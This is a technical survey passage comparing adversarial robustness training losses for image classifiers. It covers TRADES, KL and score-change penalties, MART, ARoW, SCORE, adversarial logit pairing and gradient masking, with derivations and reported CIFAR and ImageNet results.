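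$$R_{\text{rob}}(h) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\Phi(h) - R^*_\Phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \Phi\big(h(x)h(x')/\lambda\big).$$

Here $\psi$ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate, and the starred terms are the lowest values that any function can reach. TRADES drops $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{TRADES}}(h,x,y) = \Phi(y\,h(x)) + \sup_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \Phi\big(h(x)h(x')/\lambda\big).$$

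The theorem compares the robust error with the best natural error rather than the best robust error. In the striped example, no amount of training can bring the difference between the two below one half. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the robust error but does not guarantee consistency, and the same is true of the corollaries for smooth adversarial losses. Awasthi and colleagues object that the theorem covers only two classes and refers to the family of all measurable functions, whereas their own corollary covers many classes and restricted families.

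Zhang and colleagues also prove that their bound is the tightest possible over all distributions and classifiers. The classifier in their proof predicts the same class everywhere, so it has no boundary error and tests only the first term of the bound. They checked the full bound on a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error itself was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

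### Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler forms

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace $\Phi$ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy, which they describe as a heuristic. Write $p$ for the softmax probabilities at the clean input and $p'$ for those at the altered one. Awasthi and colleagues write the penalty as the cross-entropy between the two, divided by $\lambda$. Most later work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are equal. The forms differ by the entropy of the clean prediction:

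$$-\sum_k p_k \log p'_k = \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{p'_k}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')} + \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)}_{\text{entropy of } p}.$$

In the three-class example, the divergence is 0.136 and the entropy is 0.752, so the cross-entropy form is their sum, 0.888. Both forms have the same worst input because the entropy does not depend on $x'$. However, they train the weights differently because the cross-entropy form also penalises an uncertain clean prediction, even if no perturbation can change it.

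Only the cross-entropy form of the penalty bounds the boundary error. When the predicted class changes, a label drawn from $p$ and one drawn independently from $p'$ agree with probability at most one half. By Jensen's inequality, the cross-entropy is at least minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is at least $\log 2$ for any number of classes. With $\lambda \le 1$, the average of clean cross-entropy plus this penalty, divided by $\log 2$, is therefore an upper bound on the robust error. The divergence can be close to zero even when the predicted class changes. For example, if a perturbation moves the probabilities of two classes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the divergence is only 0.0008.

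The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under a similar attack. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 robustness competition with about 2,000 submissions.

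### The divergence as a weighted score change

Suppose an alteration adds $\delta_k$ to the score of class $k$. Substituting the softmax formula into the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \log\sum_k p_k e^{\delta_k} - \sum_k p_k\delta_k .$$

For small changes, this is half the variance of $\delta$ when classes are drawn with probabilities $p$. Written as a sum over all ordered pairs of classes, it becomes

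$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \frac14\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j (\delta_i - \delta_j)^2, \qquad \|\Delta' - \Delta\|_2^2 = \sum_{j \neq y} (\delta_y - \delta_j)^2 .$$

Both penalties add up squared changes in the score differences between pairs of classes, but they weight the pairs differently. The squared score-change penalty gives a weight of 1 to each pair that contains the true class and ignores pairs of wrong classes. The divergence includes every pair and weights it by the product of the two predicted probabilities, so a pair contributes little if either probability is close to zero.

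In the three-class example, $\delta = (-0.8, 0.4, 0.1)$ and the clean probabilities are (0.736, 0.164, 0.100). The approximation gives 0.117, close to the exact divergence of 0.136. The squared score change is 2.25, more than 16 times the exact divergence.

The next table uses two classes and lowers the true class's lead by 2 from different starting points.

| Score difference | Squared score change | KL divergence | Rise in cross-entropy |
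|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | 4 | 0.462 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 2 | 4 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| 8 to 6 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0021 |
| −4 to −6 | 4 | 0.020 | 1.98 |

For images the network classifies correctly, the divergence rises and falls with the increase in classification loss that the perturbation causes. As with adversarial training, the penalty shrinks once the network is confident. In the earlier linear example, where every point has the margin $m$, no finite weight norm minimises the TRADES loss either when $m$ exceeds $\gamma$, because both of its terms approach zero as the weights grow. The score-change penalty keeps the norm finite.

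In the last row, the network is confidently wrong, and the divergence is small although the cross-entropy rises by nearly 2. This is a drawback of the TRADES penalty, which does not use the label and so gives a confident mistake the same value as a confident correct answer. The penalty is even larger for a correction than for a further error, since moving the difference from −4 to −2 gives a divergence of 0.073. The score-change penalty also does not distinguish changes that help from changes that harm, but it at least gives both the same value here.

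TRADES can apply its penalty to unlabelled images because the penalty does not use the label, whereas the score-change penalty requires the true class to choose the pairs.

A small score change guarantees a small divergence. By Hoeffding's lemma, the divergence is at most one eighth of the squared range of $\delta$, and this range squared is at most twice the squared score change. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \le \tfrac14\|\Delta' - \Delta\|_2^2$$

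for changes of any size. No inequality of this kind holds in the other direction, as the row from 8 to 6 suggests: starting from a still larger score difference makes the divergence as small as one likes.

Dividing all scores by a large temperature before the softmax would make the penalties more similar. All probabilities then approach $1/n$, and the divergence becomes proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of raw scores after subtracting each set's average. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Minimising the divergence matches scores at high temperatures and labels at low ones. In their experiments, matching the scores with squared error worked better than using the divergence. This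 is only indirect evidence for robust training, where both outputs come from the same network and an attacker chooses one of the inputs.

### Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss

Cui and colleagues found that the squared-error term is present in the divergence's gradients even when the score changes are large. Their Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss separates a weighted squared error from a cross-entropy term. The separation follows from differentiating the divergence with respect to the clean scores $h_k$ and the altered scores $h'_k$:

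$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial h_k} = \sum_j p_k p_j\big[(h_k - h_j) - (h'_k - h'_j)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial h'_k} = p'_k - p_k .$$

The first expression is exactly the gradient of $\tfrac14\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j\big[(h_i - h_j) - (h'_i - h'_j)\big]^2$ with the weights $p_i p_j$ held fixed. The second is exactly the gradient of cross-entropy at the perturbed input, with the clean probabilities as soft labels.

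Suppose an alteration in a two-class problem lowers the score difference from 8 to −1. The TRADES divergence then has a gradient of size 0.003 on each clean score and 0.73 on each altered score, so it trains the network almost entirely by pulling the altered prediction towards the clean one. The squared score-change penalty has a gradient of 18 on the clean difference and −18 on the altered one, so it lowers the clean margin as strongly as it raises the altered margin. Only the clean loss opposes the drop in the clean margin, and its gradient at a score difference of 8 is just 0.0003. The linear examples showed the same pressure towards small scores, but here it acts on a single image.

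### The realisable counterexample to TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues argue for their loss over TRADES by constructing two problems in which their loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent and TRADES is not. Both problems use linear models $w \cdot x$ with unit-length weight vectors and perturbations of Euclidean norm at most $\gamma = 0.1$. The only trainable parameter is the angle $t$, which gives the direction of $w$.

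The first problem has four points:

| Point | Label | Margin at angle $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.109) | +1 | $-0.109\sin t$ |
| (0, 0.109) | −1 | $-0.109\sin t$ |
| (0.994, −0.109) | +1 | $0.994\cos t - 0.109\sin t$ |
| (−0.994, 0.109) | −1 | $0.994\cos t - 0.109\sin t$ |

A perturbation lowers every margin by 0.1, so a model is robust on all four points if both margin formulas give values above 0.1. This holds for angles between −90° and about −66.6°, which makes the problem realisable.

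For TRADES, Awasthi and colleagues use the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ in both terms. If $u$ is a point's margin, its loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-u}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(u^2 - \gamma|u|)/\lambda}\big).$$

In this example, the share of the two outer points approaches 1. These points have length 1, and their loss is lowest when $w$ points along them, at −6.3°. At that angle, the two inner points have a margin of only 0.012, so the model classifies them correctly but not robustly, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

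In the proof as stated, errors occur only on a group whose share shrinks towards zero, but the failure also occurs in less extreme cases. If all four points are equally likely and $\lambda = 1$, the best angle for TRADES is about −10° and the robust error is 50%. A much heavier penalty, with $\lambda = 0.001$, would move the best angle into the robust range.

The smooth adversarial loss uses the $\rho$-margin loss as its clean term, with $\rho = 0.109$ and $\nu = 1/\rho$. This term is zero only if every margin is at least 0.109, which happens only at −90°. The model at that angle is robust on all four points.

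The score-change penalty does not contribute to this success, because it is constant for weight vectors of fixed length (here $\gamma/\rho \approx 0.92$). Ordinary training on the $\rho$-margin loss, with no protection against perturbations, would select the same model.

The comparison is also uneven because the two methods use different losses. If TRADES uses the $\rho$-margin loss in both terms, with the same $\rho$ and $\lambda \le 0.009$, its total loss is zero at −90° and positive everywhere else. Conversely, the smooth adversarial loss fails if its clean term is logistic. With $\rho = 1$, as in PSAL's CIFAR-10 experiments, and equally likely points, its minimum is at about −17°, where the inner points have a margin of 0.03 and the robust error is again 50%.

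Fixing the length of the weights also matters. If their length could grow without limit, the logistic TRADES loss would approach zero in any robust direction, but at any point where the model is not robust, one of the loss's two terms is always at least $\log 2$. TRADES would therefore be consistent on these four points, by the same argument as for adversarial training.

### The non-realisable counterexample

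In the second problem, the inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle. Those on the right half are labelled +1, those in the lower left quarter are labelled −1, and those in the upper left quarter have either label with equal probability. The direction with the lowest robust error, 17.3%, satisfies $\sin t = \gamma = 0.1$, so $t$ is about 5.7°. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the smooth adversarial loss with $\rho = 0.3$ selects exactly this direction and that TRADES does not.

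Success depends on the choice of $\rho$. Solving the condition for the minimum at small $\rho$ gives $\sin t = \rho/3$, which equals $\gamma$ only if $\rho = 3\gamma$. With $\rho = 0.2$ the minimum is at 3.8° instead, and for any $\rho \ge 1$ it is at 18.4°, the same direction as TRADES.

Both penalties are constant in this problem, so each method only minimises its clean loss. The table compares the results in the two problems, where the points in the first are equally likely.

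| Loss | Four points: angle, robust error | Circle: angle, robust error |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin loss alone | −90°, 0% | 5.7°, 17.3% |
| Smooth adversarial, $\rho$-margin clean term | −90°, 0% | 5.7°, 17.3% |
| Smooth adversarial, logistic clean term, $\rho = 1$ | −17°, 50% | 18.4°, 20.8% |
| TRADES, logistic loss, $\lambda = 1$ | −10°, 50% | 18.4°, 20.8% |

The theorems correctly establish that, for linear models of fixed length, the $\rho$-margin loss with a well-chosen $\rho$ has an advantage over the logistic loss. They are not evidence that penalising score changes is better than penalising divergences, and they do not apply to PSAL as Awasthi and colleagues trained it, with convex clean terms.

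### Virtual adversarial training, MART and ARoW

Other methods keep the divergence but change how they search for the altered input, or how much each image counts. Virtual adversarial training (Miyato et al., 2018) preceded TRADES and also penalises the worst-case divergence from the clean prediction. This penalty needs no labels, so it suits semi-supervised learning. The search uses the second-order approximation, which treats the divergence near the clean input as a quadratic function of the perturbation. In a Euclidean ball, the worst direction is then the leading eigenvector of the matrix that defines this function. Power iteration finds this direction with little computation, whereas TRADES takes many PGD steps on the full divergence.

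MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) multiplies the divergence by $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class on the unperturbed image, so misclassified images receive the strongest penalty. MART also evaluates its classification loss on the perturbed image, so it combines adversarial training with TRADES.

Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, use the altered probability $p'_y$ instead. (This is Dongyoon Yang; the measurements of class separation are by a different group.) Their method, ARoW, has the penalty

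$$2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\,(1 - p'_y),$$

where $\lambda$ now multiplies the penalty. The weight comes from a refinement of the boundary error. A changed prediction is an adversarial mistake only if the altered prediction is wrong, and then the true class has a probability of at most one half. They therefore multiply the indicator of a changed prediction by an indicator that $p'_y$ is below one half, and replace the latter with its upper bound $2(1 - p'_y)$. Their clean term is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others.

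The TRADES penalty does not use the label, and the weighting partly corrects this. A perturbation that turns a wrong prediction into a confident correct one gets a low weight because $p'_y$ is high. The penalties for the three-class example, with every penalty coefficient set to 1, are as follows.

| Penalty | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared score change | 2.25 |
| TRADES, cross-entropy form | 0.888 |
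| TRADES, KL form | 0.136 |
| MART | 0.036 |
| ARoW | 0.141 |

MART's value is low because the model already gives the true class a fairly high probability, 0.736, on the clean image. ARoW's value is higher because the perturbation reduces that probability to 0.482.

Yang, Kong and Kim trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each method, including HAT, which adds a third term to TRADES. For this term, HAT doubles each perturbation and trains on the resulting point with a label from an ordinary network, to keep margins from becoming larger than necessary.

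| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| HAT | 86.98% | 56.81% | 54.63% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

MART is more robust than TRADES against PGD but less robust against AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim attribute this to gradient masking, where a network's gradients become less useful for finding attacks but the network is not actually robust. They also derived a bound that suggests the opposite weighting to MART's, with the strongest penalty on images the network classifies confidently and correctly. The version with this weighting clearly outperformed MART and came close to ARoW.

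Label smoothing explains some of ARoW's lead over TRADES, but ARoW still leads when both methods use it. ARoW without label smoothing reached 86.83% clean accuracy and 55.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES with it reached 86.33% and 54.66%. ARoW's gain was also larger on the test images that were least robust under ordinary adversarial training, where its weighting should help most. Among these images, ARoW was robust to a 10-step attack on 357 and TRADES on 317. Among the most robust images, the counts were 3,529 and 3,524.

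ARoW does not close the gap between the theory and the training loss. The ARoW paper acknowledges that the divergence is not an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so the objective does not bound the robust error. The paper uses the divergence to stay close to TRADES.

### SCORE and the objection to local invariance

All of these penalties encourage the network to give the same output throughout the perturbation ball. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this is the wrong goal if the true label probabilities change within the ball. Suppose a picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, another picture in its ball shows a cat with probability 0.6, and each otherwise shows a dog. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities is as accurate as possible, but it still has a score-change penalty of 1.79, because its score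 difference falls from 2.20 to 0.41, and a divergence of 0.23.

The supremum-based loss has the same problem, because it compares the prediction at every altered input with the label distribution at the clean one. Pang and colleagues consider it a paradox that the true distribution is then not the most robust model of itself. Their self-consistent robust error, SCORE, compares the prediction at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$:

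$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x,\gamma)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(\cdot|x')\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(\cdot|x')\big).$$

The true distribution has a SCORE of zero. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 samples and known probabilities, a small network trained on SCORE came close to the true probability curve, while one trained on the supremum-based loss learned a curve that was too flat.

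With real images nobody knows the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the gradients they needed, but the estimates were too noisy. They therefore replaced the divergence with a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality. Let $R_{\text{sup}}$ be the supremum-based error measured with $D$, and $C$ the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at $x$ and those elsewhere in its ball. Then

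$$|R_{\text{sup}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{sup}} + C .$$

Lowering $R_{\text{sup}}$ lowers the upper bound, but lowering $R_{\text{sup}}$ below $C$ raises the lower bound again. In a toy problem with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE fell for about the first 100 training steps and then rose, even though $R_{\text{sup}}$ kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain robust overfitting.

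Plain distances trained poorly, so the practical method replaces the divergence with the squared Euclidean distance between probability vectors, which is 0.105 in the three-class example. Pang and colleagues report top-ranked results under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a million additional generated images. These results support the change of distance more than the new definition of robustness, because the practical loss still encourages local invariance by comparing predictions on perturbed inputs with a target from the clean input.

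How far the objection applies to photographs depends on $C$, which cannot be computed exactly. If each label is certain and stays the same throughout the ball, $C$ is zero and SCORE equals the supremum-based error. The measured distances between classes on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this at the usual radius but do not prove it. Constant probabilities would then be the right goal for a classifier, but the score-change penalty also penalises changes in score that barely affect the probabilities. When a perturbation lowers the score difference from 8 to 6, the probability of the true class falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, but the squared penalty is 4.

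## Logit pairing and other penalties on score distance

Penalties on the distance between clean and altered scores predate the smooth adversarial loss. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added such a penalty to adversarial training and reported a sevenfold gain in robust accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Within months, a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to almost zero.

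### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training teaches a network to label an altered cat picture "cat", but nothing in its loss links the altered picture to the particular picture it came from. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds this link. To the cross-entropy on a batch of clean and altered images it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\|h(\tilde x) - h(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector of all $n$ class scores and $\tilde x$ is the altered image that a PGD attack on the classification loss produces. The penalty thus compares raw scores instead of score differences, and its search maximises the loss instead of the distance.

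The distance at $\tilde x$ can be far below the largest distance in the ball, even when the model is linear and the searches are perfect. Suppose an input has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, both initially zero, and the ball has a Euclidean radius of 0.1. The true class always scores 0, one rival scores $-1 - 5a$ and the other scores $-12 - 50b$. Cross-entropy is highest when $a$ is about −0.1, which raises the closer rival's score by 0.5, from −1 to −0.5. Lowering $b$ by 0.1 instead raises the distant rival's score by 5, from −12 to −7, but barely affects the loss. The squared distances are 0.25 and 25, so ALP's penalty is a hundredth of the largest possible value.

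ALP's smaller distance can still be large enough to bound the worst-case loss. Cross-entropy is 1-Lipschitz in the score differences, so its rise at any input is at most the change in score differences there. If the attack finds the maximum of the loss, the unsquared distance at that input is enough (with a factor of $\sqrt2$ for raw scores), and the penalty ignores harmless changes such as the one in $b$. But if the attack stops at an input with a low loss, the distance there may be too small to bound the worst-case loss.

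Kannan and colleagues also compared ALP with virtual adversarial training, which penalises a divergence at the perturbation that maximises it, and found that ALP consistently did better on MNIST. They suggest this may be because the gradients of the divergence can shrink towards zero, or because the divergence does not change when all scores shift by the same amount, whereas ALP also keeps the average score steady. The score-change penalty avoids the gradient problem but is also unaffected by uniform shifts, so it is unclear whether it would perform more like ALP or virtual adversarial training.

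The same paper introduced two penalties that need no attack and take less compute. Clean logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the scores of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the scores. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, which took many times the compute.

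On ImageNet, with a radius of 16/255, ALP reached 27.9% robust accuracy and adversarial training reached 3.9%. Both figures are for targeted attacks of at most ten steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network predict one particular wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that can cause any mistake.

### The attacks of 2018

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the radius of 16/255, the targeted attacks and the assumption that the attacker knows all the weights, but let PGD run for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for this model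 but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface for the ALP model than for an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps to attack the ALP model but still succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues also criticise the objective because the released version applies the classification loss only to clean images. That cannot fully explain ALP's weakness, since TRADES does the same and remains robust under AutoAttack.

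Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties on smaller datasets. They varied the attack's step size and number of steps, and repeated it from up to 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The table gives accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack and under their strongest attack. The radius is 76.5/255 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), it is 16/255, twice the usual size.

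| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training on half clean, half altered images | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
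| The same with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |

The two penalties that need little computation gave almost no robustness. ALP still did modestly better than adversarial training on mixed batches, but when all training images were altered, it made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy on MNIST from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images per dataset, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

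ALP with a classification loss on clean images only is the closest of these methods to a smooth adversarial loss. It matched or beat adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its performance collapsed on Tiny ImageNet. One difference is that training on Tiny ImageNet used targeted attacks, which push the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The resulting input need not have the highest loss or the largest score change in the ball, so a small score distance at that input is weak evidence that the distance is small at other inputs in the ball.

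### Gradient masking

These failures are cases of gradient masking. A gradient-based attack finds a misclassified input only if following the slope of the loss leads to it. Training can make the loss nearly flat around each image, or create many small local maxima where the search stops, without removing the misclassified inputs. The attack then fails, and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

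Repeating the attack from new starting points finds some of the mistakes that a single run misses. If one random start in a thousand leads to a mistake, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and 10,000 runs have a 99.995% chance. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses that 10,000 runs reached on individual MNIST images and found that, for some images, the attack reached a high loss only from a good starting point.

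Attacks that avoid exact gradients do not always expose a model's weakness. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values at random nearby points, left accuracy on MNIST at 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing. A cruder check is to allow larger perturbations. With a maximum-norm radius of half the colour scale, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% on CIFAR-10. If the accuracy measured under an attack at that radius is higher, the attack has failed.

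### Masking and the score-change penalty

The exact score-change penalty rules out masking, because no input in the ball can be misclassified if the penalty is smaller than the clean margin. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing offer no such guarantee, even when computed exactly, because neither involves a perturbation. For example, dividing all scores by ten shrinks both of their penalties without correcting any misclassification. It also shrinks the score-change penalty, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor.

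PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM estimate the penalty with a ten-step search, which can have the same fault. Training can lower the estimate by flattening the scores or by making the search stop early, and the computed loss is the same either way. Adversarial training also runs this risk, and its one-step versions sometimes fail this way. The problem is less serious because the search follows the score distance, while most attacks follow a classification loss. An ordinary attack may therefore still succeed against a network on which the search fails, so it provides a partly independent test.

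The most direct test would be to measure the score change again after training, with far more steps and many starts. If the ten-step estimate for an image were 0.5 and a longer search found 3, training would have reduced mainly the estimate rather than the true worst-case change. On small networks, interval bounds could give an upper limit on that change. Much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD would also be a warning, though a less specific one. The published AutoAttack results for PSAL and ADV-COMP-SUM are evidence against a collapse like those of 2018.

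Some of ALP's benefit is real, but PGD alone overstates it. Xin Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) retrained ALP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. With an 18-layer network, ALP was more accurate than adversarial training under 20-step PGD (52.37% against 50.29%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (46.13% against 46.33%). With a larger network, ALP's gain was 4.8 points under PGD and 1.9 under AutoAttack.

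Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, still mention gradient masking as a criticism of penalties that keep scores small. Their own term works on probabilities and has the opposite aim, widening the gaps between the probability of the true class and the others when the network classifies an altered image correctly.

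### Continual robust training

Dai and colleagues maximise the distance directly, as the smooth adversarial loss does, but they aim to keep a network robust as new kinds of attack appear. Updating the network on a new attack tends to destroy its robustness to earlier ones.

Their theorem bounds the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. For attack $j$, let $L_j$ be the expected loss and $S_j(x)$ the largest Euclidean distance by which the attack can move the raw scores of image $x$. Number the attacks so that $L_1 \ge L_2$. If the classification loss is $K$-Lipschitz in the scores and lies between 0 and $M$, then for $N$ independently drawn images, with probability at least $1 - q$,

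$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{K}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(S_1(x_i) + S_2(x_i)\big) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/q)}{2N}} .$$

The argument resembles the derivation of the smooth adversarial loss. Each attack can change the loss from its clean value by at most $K$ times the score change it causes, so the two losses differ by at most $K$ times the sum. The last term accounts for the error of estimating from a sample, and is 0.014 for $M = 1$, 10,000 test images and $q = 0.05$. Cross-entropy does not meet the assumptions because it is unbounded, and the zero-one loss is bounded but not Lipschitz. The $\rho$-margin loss satisfies both conditions.

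The theorem gives only limited support to Dai and colleagues' inference that penalising score changes under one attack should help against others. If the second attack finds the highest loss in a set that includes the clean image, $L_2$ is at least the clean loss, and the bound does not need its second distance. The remaining distance is the score change under the more damaging attack, which is often the one the defender has not yet seen. Penalising score changes under the known attack reduces this distance only if score changes under both attacks decrease together, which has to be tested by experiment.

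Dai and colleagues' own penalty uses the largest distance from the clean input's scores. For comparison, they also tested variation regularisation, an earlier penalty on the largest distance between the scores of any two inputs in the ball. The variation penalty is never smaller than theirs and, by the triangle inequality, is at most twice as large. If the ball lets a single score move from 0 to 1 or to −1, their penalty is 1 and the variation penalty is 2. If the score can only rise to 1, both are 1.

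The main experiment used a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5. The network was then tested against that attack and three others, including StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, and ReColor, which changes an image's colours.

| Test | No penalty | Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 69.70% | 69.84% |
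| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| StAdv | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| ReColor | 44.94% | 65.46% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 1.24% | 31.27% |

The penalty hardly affected robustness to the known attack and greatly improved it against the new ones, but the evidence for the larger gains is weaker. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the Euclidean and maximum-norm tests, where robustness rose by 0.1 and 5.6 points. They used 20-step searches for StAdv and ReColor, where it rose by 46 and 21 points. Given the experience with logit pairing, these larger gains need confirmation from longer attacks with many restarts.

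The penalty also helped preserve robustness to earlier attacks when the network was updated for new ones. Updating on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 69.70% to 45.45% without the penalty, and from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. After updates for all four attacks, using one known attack per batch, accuracy under the worst of the four was 34.92% with the penalty and 29.44% without. Updating on the most damaging known attack for each image, without a penalty, did slightly better at 36.02%, but the last update took 8.45 hours instead of 3.35. Training a new network on the worst of all four attacks reached 37.44% in 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the whole sequence of updates with the penalty.

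Further tests with twelve attacks suggest that the exact form of the penalty matters little for unseen attacks. For networks trained against maximum-norm perturbations, accuracy under the worst of the twelve was 1.31% without a penalty, 5.52% with the distance from the clean scores, 5.08% with variation regularisation and 8.36% with the distance under uniform random noise. Random noise gave the highest accuracy even though it estimates the largest score change poorly, so estimating that change accurately is probably not what helps against unseen attacks.

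### Matching relative scores

Liu and colleagues argue that ALP demands too much by matching the absolute sizes of the scores, since clean and altered images follow different distributions. They match only the relative sizes. Their penalty, NMSE (normalised mean square error), divides each score vector by its length first:

$$(1 - p_y)\,\bigg\|\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2} - \frac{h(\tilde x)}{\|h(\tilde x)\|_2}\bigg\|_2^2 ,$$

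where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class on the clean image and $\tilde x$ again comes from an attack on cross-entropy. The training loss is cross-entropy on the altered image plus five times this penalty.

In the three-class example, the scores change from (2.0, 0.5, 0) to (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). ALP's squared distance is 0.81, and the normalised squared distance is 0.161, which the factor $1 - p_y$ reduces to 0.042. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change the normalised distance, so a network cannot lower it by shrinking its scores, although it can lower the score-change penalty that way.

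Normalising the scores gives a network a different way to reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. In the example, adding 10 to every score, clean and altered, changes no probability but cuts the normalised distance from 0.161 to 0.002, because the two score vectors then point in almost the same direction. A network could do this through the biases of its last layer. Subtracting the average score before normalising would prevent it.

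With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, NMSE had 84.77% clean accuracy and 46.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.74% and 46.13% for ALP. NMSE's main benefit is therefore avoiding ALP's loss of clean accuracy. It gained only about 0.3 points under AutoAttack over adversarial training alone. The experiment does not separate the effect of normalising from that of the factor $1 - p_y$.

Liu and colleagues combine the penalty with parameter interpolation. After epoch $k$, they replace the weights with a mixture of the previous mixture and the newly trained weights, in which the previous mixture has a share of $(k+1)/(k+10)$. This share rises from 18% after the first epoch to 91% after the ninetieth. The interpolation steadies training and reduces robust overfitting. The next table compares losses for a 32-layer network, all trained with this interpolation.

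| Loss | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.56% | 48.35% | 60.09% | 29.47% |
| ALP | 83.35% | 52.35% | 59.25% | 28.94% |
| TRADES | 82.08% | 53.73% | 59.78% | 29.25% |
| NMSE | 85.04% | 53.83% | 61.04% | 30.07% |

On CIFAR-10, all three penalties improve robustness by at least four points, and NMSE reduces clean accuracy the least. On CIFAR-100, only NMSE improves on adversarial training, by 0.6 points.

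### Language models and image encoders

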